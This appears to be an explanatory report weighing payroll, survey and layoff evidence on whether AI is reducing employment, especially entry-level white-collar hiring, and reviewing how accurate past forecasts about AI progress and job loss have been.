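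The gap is also small compared with the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A firm with 1,000 staff would have had at most 57 young people in exposed jobs. If those jobs had grown 10 percent, it would now have 63, but after an 11 percent fall it has 51. The difference of 12 jobs is 1.2 percent of the firm's original staff. If AI caused the entire gap and every US employer were like ADP's clients, the country would be missing at most about two million jobs.

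Employers created the gap by hiring fewer beginners. Since 2022, young people have become less likely to leave or lose a job, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The fall in hiring matches the first stage Amodei described to Axios, in which firms stop opening new posts before they replace anyone. The payroll records show no sign of his last stage, in which firms replace existing staff. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

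The strongest reason to suspect AI is the kind of occupation in which young people's employment fell. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ) of such use. They found no such fall where Claude mostly helps. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because firms could often have sent the same tasks abroad.

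### Whether other records agree

A working paper from the US Census Bureau, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), tracks new graduates by field of study rather than occupation, so a computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop still counts as a computer science graduate. Among the most AI-exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Hinton expected AI to make most people poorer, and for this group the fall in pay is the larger of the two effects. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks such research strengthens the case that AI is to blame but does not rule out another cause, the technology industry's cuts after its earlier hiring spree.

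Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in ADP's records, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey. The survey estimate's margin of error runs from 5.5 points behind to 1 point ahead, so it is consistent with no gap.

The two sources agree on office work, however, with a gap in professional, information and financial services of 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. They disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs well ahead. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The payroll sample also contains few very small firms, so it would miss young people who found exposed jobs at start-ups. The national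 loss is probably smaller than the payroll figure, even if the pattern in offices is real.

### White-collar jobs missing from the trend

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs among workers of all ages by extending the 2005 to 2019 growth trend for about seven years. Lowering the assumed annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points reduces the 2026 trend level by about 230,000 jobs, and lowering it by about 0.65 points removes the whole shortfall. Growth in white-collar employment might well have slowed anyway, because the labour force is no longer growing.

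The gap in white-collar jobs is also about 1.5 million when measured against total job growth instead of the old trend. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Total employment therefore grew by 3.7 million, or about 2.4 percent, from roughly 155 million. If white-collar jobs had grown at that rate, there would be about 800,000 more of them instead of 700,000 fewer.

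The agreement makes it harder to dismiss the gap as a product of the trend line, but it does not show that AI caused the gap. Technology companies had hired very heavily for two years before April 2023, which makes that month an unusually high starting point. Demand for nurses and care workers also grew as the population aged, which would lower the white-collar share of jobs even without AI.

The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output has kept growing. Together these industries produce over 40 percent of US output. A fall in demand would have reduced both jobs and output. Instead, these industries are producing more per worker, which could be because of AI or because companies cut staff they never needed.

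In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share barely changed. The drop is in the same direction as the payroll study's finding, but it is small. If an average of 20 in every 100 advertisements were for entry-level jobs, a drop of this size would leave 18 or 19.

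Even if AI caused the whole decline, white-collar jobs are disappearing far more slowly than the forecasts require. Anthropic outlined three scenarios for the US job market in September 2026. The most eye-catching figure, in the headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, is a loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. That is about 133,000 jobs a month, based on the Burning Glass count of 31.9 million. The actual decline since April 2023 has averaged about 17,000 a month, an eighth of that.

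### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month, so the layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3 percent of the total. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the number attributed to AI in October at only about 1,200.

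The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, sets these 208,000 layoffs against 319,000 construction jobs from building data centres. One figure should not be subtracted from the other, because the 208,000 includes people who lost a job in 2023 and found another within weeks, while the 319,000 is the bank's estimate of how far construction employment linked to data centres is above its trend. The construction jobs also go to different people, since a graphic designer cannot easily become an electrician. The comparison shows that AI investment is currently raising employment in some places, so the national employment total is a poor measure of how many workers AI has replaced.

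The layoff count may be too high, since companies have a reason to engage in what Altman called "AI-washing". Wilkins also doubts that AI is behind the layoffs, citing a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that AI users work 90 minutes more a day than non-users. This is weak evidence, because busy people may be more likely to use AI and hours worked don't measure output.

The count may also be too low. Some companies will avoid mentioning AI because the public dislikes it, and a company that does not replace people who leave has no layoffs to announce. If most of the adjustment is in hiring, as the payroll records suggest, layoff announcements leave out most of it.

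Unemployment insurance claims are a better source than employers' public statements, because workers file them regardless of any incentive employers have to exaggerate AI's role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that researchers at the California Policy Lab found suggestive evidence in the state's claims that college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs were more likely to be laid off. The claims do not show whether AI caused any particular layoff.

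Goldman sees effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. In August its analysts described them as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". A memo that circulated in late October reported that they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

Workers who lose AI-exposed jobs may face serious setbacks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that those aged 35 and older are hurt most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the payroll finding that young workers are worst affected, because few older workers have lost their jobs to AI so far, though those who have find it harder to start again.

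Joseph Briggs of Goldman has estimated that AI could displace one in 11 workers, or about 15 million people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The effect on unemployment depends on how quickly this happens. The number of displaced workers unemployed at any time is roughly the number displaced per year multiplied by the average number of years they spend looking for work. If AI displaced 15 million people over ten years and each took six months to find work, about 750,000 would be unemployed at once, adding 0.4 points to the unemployment rate. If the same displacement happened over two years, it would add 2.2 points. Neither increase would bring unemployment close to 10 percent, although the search could take longer than six months if the new jobs require retraining.

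### Evidence from Denmark, Britain and elsewhere

Danish data allow a more direct test than any US source because they show which workers use AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of pay and hours. It compares workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, before and after chatbots arrived.

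"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects," a 2025 study of Danish workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations it covered, and ruled out an average effect larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. If an office of 100 people turned all of that saving into job cuts, it would lose three jobs, compared with 90 if one person could do the work of ten, as Hinton predicted.

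This is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. The surveys came before firms had AI agents that could do long tasks alone, so they cannot show the effects of those agents in 2026. The main results also concern the pay and hours of people who already had jobs, while the US evidence points to effects on people who were never hired.

In a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent at firms across the European Union, and they found no fall in employment. Successful firms may be the first to buy AI, which would make its effect on jobs look better than it is, so the researchers predicted each European firm's use of AI from that of similar American firms.

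The British results are closer to the American ones. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found in 2025 that firms whose work was more exposed to AI had reduced total employment by 4.5 percent, and junior positions by 5.8 percent, relative to less exposed firms. Like the payroll study, this one measures what AI could do in a firm, not whether the firm used it. The gap between junior and other staff is much narrower than in the American data.

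For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent of the firms reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, which would be about 1.2 million jobs in the United States. Their forecasts can be wrong too, but they decide how many staff to hire.

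Outside the rich world, the best figures concern call centres, where worldwide employment is falling slowly while the Philippine outsourcing industry grows.

### Whether the mix of US jobs is changing faster

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, asked whether American workers are moving between occupations unusually quickly. Gimbel and colleagues published its first study, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, in October 2025, with a co-author from the Brookings Institution. They used an index of dissimilarity:

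D = ½ × (the sum, over all occupations, of the change in each one's share of jobs, ignoring plus and minus signs)

If office jobs fall from 50 to 47 percent of the total, care jobs rise from 20 to 23 percent and all other jobs stay at 30 percent, D is 3 percent. That is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix.

Since ChatGPT came out, the index has risen only about one point more than it did over a similar period in the early years of the internet, and part of the rise began before ChatGPT. McKinsey Quarterly summarizes the lab's position as that there is no clear sign of AI's effects across the whole economy, but there is a growing difference between younger and older graduates that AI could explain.

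The effects that other researchers report would be hard to detect with the index. Moving 1.5 million jobs out of white-collar work, in an economy with about 160 million jobs, raises D by only 0.9 points, so Yale's result is compatible with a shortfall as large as the one Burning Glass found. Although the index is a good test of whether AI is transforming the whole labour market, it does not reliably show whether AI is making it harder for beginners to get hired.

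In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7 percent lower after 2023. They infer that firms are using AI to hold down pay instead of cutting jobs.

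The payroll records do not support this, since they show little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers of the same age. Edlich and Slok also found the largest effect, 24.3 percent, among service workers, and none among top earners. If AI were responsible, one would expect the reverse, because AI is best at the work that well-paid people do at computers. Low-paid workers had unusually large pay rises during the pandemic, and a return to normal would look much the same in Edlich and Slok's data.

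McCrory, at Anthropic, likewise found that unemployment had not risen faster in the occupations where Claude automates most. *What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that AI's overall effect on employment is likely to be small and that new graduates' difficulties may be partly due to AI.

### Separating AI from the other explanations

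Most of the disagreement is about what caused the gap for young workers. Each explanation implies something different about where the gap should appear and how it should change over time. The table checks these implications against the payroll study, comparing people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The unadjusted gap is 17.9 percentage points.

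| Explanation | What it predicts | What the payroll records show |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates from 2022 | The gap disappears among occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates | It is 17.8 points |
| Companies undoing their pandemic hiring | The gap returns to its pre-pandemic level and stays there | It was back at that level by late 2022 and has since gone about 17 points beyond it |
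| A slump in technology companies | The gap disappears without them | It narrows only slightly |
| Remote work, which makes beginners harder to train | The gap disappears once remote work is taken into account | It is 15.2 points |
| A weak market for all graduates | The gap disappears among occupations with similar shares of graduates | It is 9.1 points |

Interest rates are the weakest explanation. AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to them, because rate rises mainly affect work such as construction. However, this measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and is based mostly on goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate rises hurt software start-ups, which depended on cheap money from investors.

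In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same three researchers adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm at once and found that the decline in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024. Other causes therefore probably explain at least part of the drop in 2022 and 2023. An AI effect starting in 2024 is also more believable, since few companies had changed how they worked within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers concede that these firm-level estimates have since become more sensitive to the choice of method.

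Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* lists the growing number of graduates and President Trump's tariffs among the causes of the weak job market in 2025. If more graduates are competing for the same jobs, the unadjusted gap overstates the effect of AI.

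Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may harm graduates' employment because of their education, since universities teach written-down knowledge, which language models are best at reproducing. On that view, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. They also found the gap in occupations with few graduates, where the most exposed jobs shrank and the least exposed grew, which a surplus of graduates cannot easily explain. The two estimates, 18 and 9 points, are best read as the ends of a range, though AI may not account for all of even the lower one.

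The evidence conflicts on whether remote work explains the apparent effect of AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, according to McKinsey Quarterly. Lambert and Schindler, who studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. It does not in the payroll records, where the gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. It will be hard to tell whether the difference comes from the data or the methods until someone runs both tests on the same people.

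The best way to separate AI's effect from other influences on employment is to compare similar firms that did and did not adopt it, as the Danish study did, using data from 2025 and 2026. ADP's records do not identify firms, so the researchers compared states instead. They found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But the states with the most AI users also tend to have the most technology companies, so this comparison is open to some of the same objections as the original one.

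Comparisons between firms can also mislead. A growing company has money for new software and is hiring anyway, so AI can appear to create jobs that would have existed without it. A struggling company may buy AI to cut costs, so AI can appear to cause job losses that would have happened anyway. A more reliable test would study firms that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a supplier adding it to software they already used.

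The next recession may provide another test of the forecasts. Briggs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, which would explain why the 2026 data show little job loss without ruling out large losses later. Because unemployment rises in any recession, the useful evidence would be which jobs were lost. In past downturns, construction and manufacturing lost a much larger share of their jobs than office work did. If accountants, programmers and marketing staff lost jobs faster than builders and factory workers, and employers did not rehire them when sales recovered, interest rates and pandemic hiring would not explain the losses well.

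## Studies of how accurate forecasts about AI have been

A single forecast, such as Hinton's about radiologists or Elon Musk's about driverless cars, cannot show whether forecasters as a group tend to be early or late. Researchers have therefore collected old predictions, surveyed thousands of AI specialists and run tournaments in which people put probabilities on fixed questions. Most of these forecasts are about what AI can do. Probabilistic forecasts of employment are newer, and hardly any have reached their deadlines.

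### Predictions that AI is about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had found in publications since 1950. Of these, 95 included some estimate of when AI would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer in a survey of experts. A survey of many people therefore counted as one prediction.

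Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 that had already failed followed much the same pattern. One explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work look important but cannot be proved wrong for most of their career. A rival theory, that experts expect AI to arrive just before they die, had little support. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

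Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost the same answers, with 34 percent of expert predictions and 39 percent of non-expert predictions in the 16-to-25-year range. That comparison rests on a mistake, which Katja Grace (2016) describes in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and both men accept. To separate the two groups, they had used a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

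Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. The share that gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 percent for researchers working on AGI, 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. These shares are based on small numbers of predictions, but the people trying to build human-level AI were more optimistic than other AI researchers. Amodei, Altman and Suleyman are trying to build it today.

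Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor, because experts' judgment is good mainly when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who predicts AI in twenty years may never have to revise the method. Amodei's forecast of three to six months and Suleyman's of 18 months are short enough for the forecaster to learn from a miss.

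### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Grace also led a series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first, which 352 people answered in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the third, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023.

The surveys' questions about full automation asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each a 50 percent chance.

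| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is made of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, there would be no occupation left that they could not do. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities:

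- Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption.
- Before the question about occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case may have pushed their dates back.
- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does.
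- Some people may have answered the question about occupations as if it concerned adoption, despite the instruction.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability of the event by a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

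The researchers drew a probability curve for each person and averaged the curves, which can widen the gap further. Suppose six people out of ten think automation has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2070, while the other four think it will never come. The average probability is then only 30 percent in 2045 and does not reach 50 percent until the early 2060s. A minority who think automation will never come, or not for centuries, can therefore delay the combined date by decades. The 2023 answers fit this, since the dates for a 10 percent chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

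The wording of forecasting questions complicates Suleyman's defence that he meant tasks, not jobs. Specialists give much later dates when asked about occupations than about tasks, even when the two questions are logically almost equivalent. One person's date for tasks and another's date for jobs can therefore differ by decades mainly because of the wording.

### Milestones that arrived early

The 2023 survey also asked when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could build a system to do them within a year. The task expected to become feasible last was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2050.

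On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the proof came 24 years before the survey's forecast date. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the proof does not quite meet the condition about human input. OpenAI's results from October 2026 come closer to meeting it. The company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, and Retraction Watch reported solutions or progress on 372.

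Armstrong and Sotala had used the same hypothesis as an example in 2012, 14 years before Claude helped to prove it. They thought people could predict "grind", meaning progress that needs only work and money, much better than insight, and they took the hypothesis's great age as a hint that nobody was about to prove it.

The researchers in the survey also misjudged the order in which machines would gain abilities. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house by 2040, ten years before one could solve a famous mathematical problem, but a machine solved such a problem first. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics.

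A forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2050 leaves some chance that the milestone comes earlier, so one early arrival does not prove that the survey was badly wrong. A stronger test would use the probability that forecasters gave to what happened.

### Low odds for results that AI soon achieved

Those probabilities come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts on 172 questions about dangers to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions now have answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

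| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

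The superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for the Olympiad has a Brier score of 0.95, slightly worse than the estimated 0.90 for Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists. The two forecasts erred in opposite directions.

General improvements in language models raised the scores on every test, so it is fairer to count the four results as one large surprise than as four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

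The institute measured overall accuracy in standard deviations. A forecaster one standard deviation above the middle does better than about 84 percent of people. The most and least accurate groups of experts and superforecasters were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median, at about the 3rd percentile. The median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual.

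Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. That also explains how superforecasters could do so badly on AI and still score well overall.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed about 10,000. Removing more would have required companies to build and pay for plants, whereas a high score on an AI test requires only one good model.

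The researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier series of forecasting contests on AI tests from 2021 to 2023, with a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and were still doing so in the second year, while machine learning researchers had improved, evidently helped by feedback.

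### Forecasts by people who follow AI closely

By 2025 some forecasters had stopped underestimating how quickly AI test scores would rise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of that year.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
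| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were not typical. Most had signed up through an AI newsletter or social media, and half the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were close on two of the tests, but they underestimated progress on Cybench and slightly overestimated it on software repairs.

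Their record on effects outside the laboratory was mixed. Some of those who forecast a big rise in public concern expected AI to disrupt the job market, but there was less disruption than they expected. The group underestimated AI revenue, however, by almost half. Many assumed that it would double or triple in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that it grew almost fivefold. Revenue is a rough measure of adoption, so even enthusiasts can underestimate how quickly the use of AI grows, as well as how quickly its abilities improve.

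The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, which answers questions every month, has again underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so scores on later sets could be lower.

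Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel also forecast METR's measure of the longest software task that AI can complete, this time at an 80 percent success rate. The measure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

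The panel's long-range forecast is still cautious. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for when is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. This definition sets a higher bar than Suleyman's latest forecast, which is better-than-human work on "many, if not most" digital tasks by 2028, but the dates are far apart.

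### Current forecasts of employment

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about the US economy, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. The survey described three possible levels of AI ability in 2030. In the scenario with the fastest progress, AI outperforms all paralegals, customer service agents, clerical workers and freelance software engineers, and works as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance of being the closest of the three to what happens.

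Even in that scenario, the median economist forecast unemployment of 6 percent, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. That is well below Amodei's 10 to 20 percent. But the economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force, meaning those working or looking for work, to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, with an 80 percent range of 45.5 to 61 percent for 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

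Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mostly because the experts disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If that is right, more accurate forecasts of AI test scores would resolve little of the dispute about jobs.

Metaculus, a platform that combines its members' forecasts, publishes probabilities for US employment in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Those given here are from 5 December 2026. The forecasters see a one-in-four chance of a figure below the lower quartile and the same chance of one above the upper quartile.

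| Measure | Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employment, change from 2025 | 2027 | −2.3% | 0% | +1.8% |
| All employment, change from 2025 | 2030 | −6.2% | −0.9% | +3.2% |
| All employment, change from 2025 | 2035 | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% |
| Software developers, change from 2025 | 2030 | −21.9% | −6.7% | +5.3% |
| Financial specialists, change from 2025 | 2030 | −14.3% | −3.3% | +4.1% |
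| Lawyers and law clerks, change from 2025 | 2030 | −8.8% | −0.5% | +7.1% |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 2030 | 7.1% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The lower end of Amodei's forecast, 10 percent unemployment, would mean about 10.4 million fewer people in work, or 6.3 percent of the 165 million Americans now employed. Metaculus forecasters' lower quartile for 2030 is a 6.2 percent fall, so they see a slightly less than one-in-four chance of a drop as large as Amodei's from any cause, including retirement and lower immigration.

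Metaculus also asks what would happen if AI stopped improving on tests. In that case, the median forecast for 2030 is that employment rises 0.9 percent instead of falling 0.9 percent. The difference, about three million jobs, is a rough estimate of how many jobs the forecasters expect further AI progress to eliminate. It may be too low, because a halt in AI progress could also cause an investment slump that destroys jobs.

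Only about 30 to 60 people contributed to each of these forecasts, and they have no track record on this subject yet. In mid-2026 the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, surveyed a panel whose members on average expected US unemployment to reach 4.37 percent by December 2026 and 4.38 percent by June 2027. The November rate was 4.0 percent, so the panel has been too pessimistic so far, though a shrinking labour force helped to lower the rate. Of the panel's members, 52 percent thought AI would be at least a mild drag on employment over the following year, and 35 percent expected a net gain.

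### Too slow on tests, too fast on jobs?

Groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test results would improve, while the best-known predictions of mass job loss have overestimated the pace of change wherever their deadlines have passed. The two records are hard to compare because the underestimates come mainly from surveys and tournaments, and the overestimates from prominent individuals speaking in public. Economists and Metaculus members expect modest changes in employment. Prominent individuals have also overestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, as Simon did in the 1960s and Hinton did in his five-year forecast about radiologists. The contrast may therefore depend as much on who is forecasting as on what they are forecasting.

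Selective memory also distorts the record of past forecasts. Writers still quote Simon's twenty-year forecast, but far fewer mention a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took at a London lecture series in 1972. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most respondents thought something like human-level machine intelligence was 50 or more years away. AI did not reach human level by 1992, so they did much better than someone who had predicted twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala's database gives a whole survey the same weight as one person's published claim, so it probably overstates how optimistic AI researchers were.

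Deadlines create a further bias, because the earliest forecasts are scored first. Suppose that twenty people each name a different year for mass job loss, from 2021 to 2040, and that it comes in 2030. At the end of 2026, the six earliest forecasts have failed and nobody can score the other fourteen. Every forecast scored so far was too early, although the group as a whole was centred on the right year. Forecasts without a date are never scored, and most of what Hinton has said about jobs since 2025 has no date.

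Lists of AI achievements have the opposite bias. If a forecast gives a milestone a 50 percent chance of happening by 2050, the only error that can show up by 2026 is that the forecast was too slow, because a list of achievements leaves out milestones that haven't happened. This is partly why the Riemann proof stands out. The forecast dates for the survey's other late milestones have not passed, so none of them can be overdue yet.

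Tournaments avoid much of this, because the organisers choose the questions in advance and score them whether or not anything dramatic happens. The 2022 tournament and Steinhardt's contests still show that forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, although the 2025 survey suggests that people who follow AI closely have largely corrected the error. There is no comparable evidence yet that forecasts of job loss predict it too soon. The Metaculus questions about 2027 will provide some evidence on this. The 2022 tournament also included a question about labour force participation in rich countries that will be settled in 2030, when the institute will be able to score the same people on both AI and work.

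## Whether automating tasks removes jobs

Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Much of that disagreement concerns what happens to a job once AI can do most of its tasks. Under the employment formula, if AI takes over a share s of the labour in a product, output has to grow to 1 / (1 − s) times its old level to keep everyone employed. If s is 80 percent, output has to reach five times its old level.

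| Share of labour that AI takes over | Growth in output needed to keep employment steady | Per year, over ten years | Per year, over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 15% |
| 80% | 5 times | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 58% |

US radiology caseloads, by comparison, grew about 3 percent a year between 2018 and early 2025. People who expect office jobs to survive therefore have to argue either that AI will take over much less than 80 percent of the labour, even if it can do 80 percent of the tasks, or that customers will buy far more of the work.

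### Why a job may outlast its tasks

Jensen Huang argues that a job's tasks are only a means to its purpose. In The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, he says that writing code is a task, but a software engineer's purpose is to solve problems. In a July 2026 talk to start-up founders, he predicted that companies would hire more engineers because they have a large "backlog of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*).

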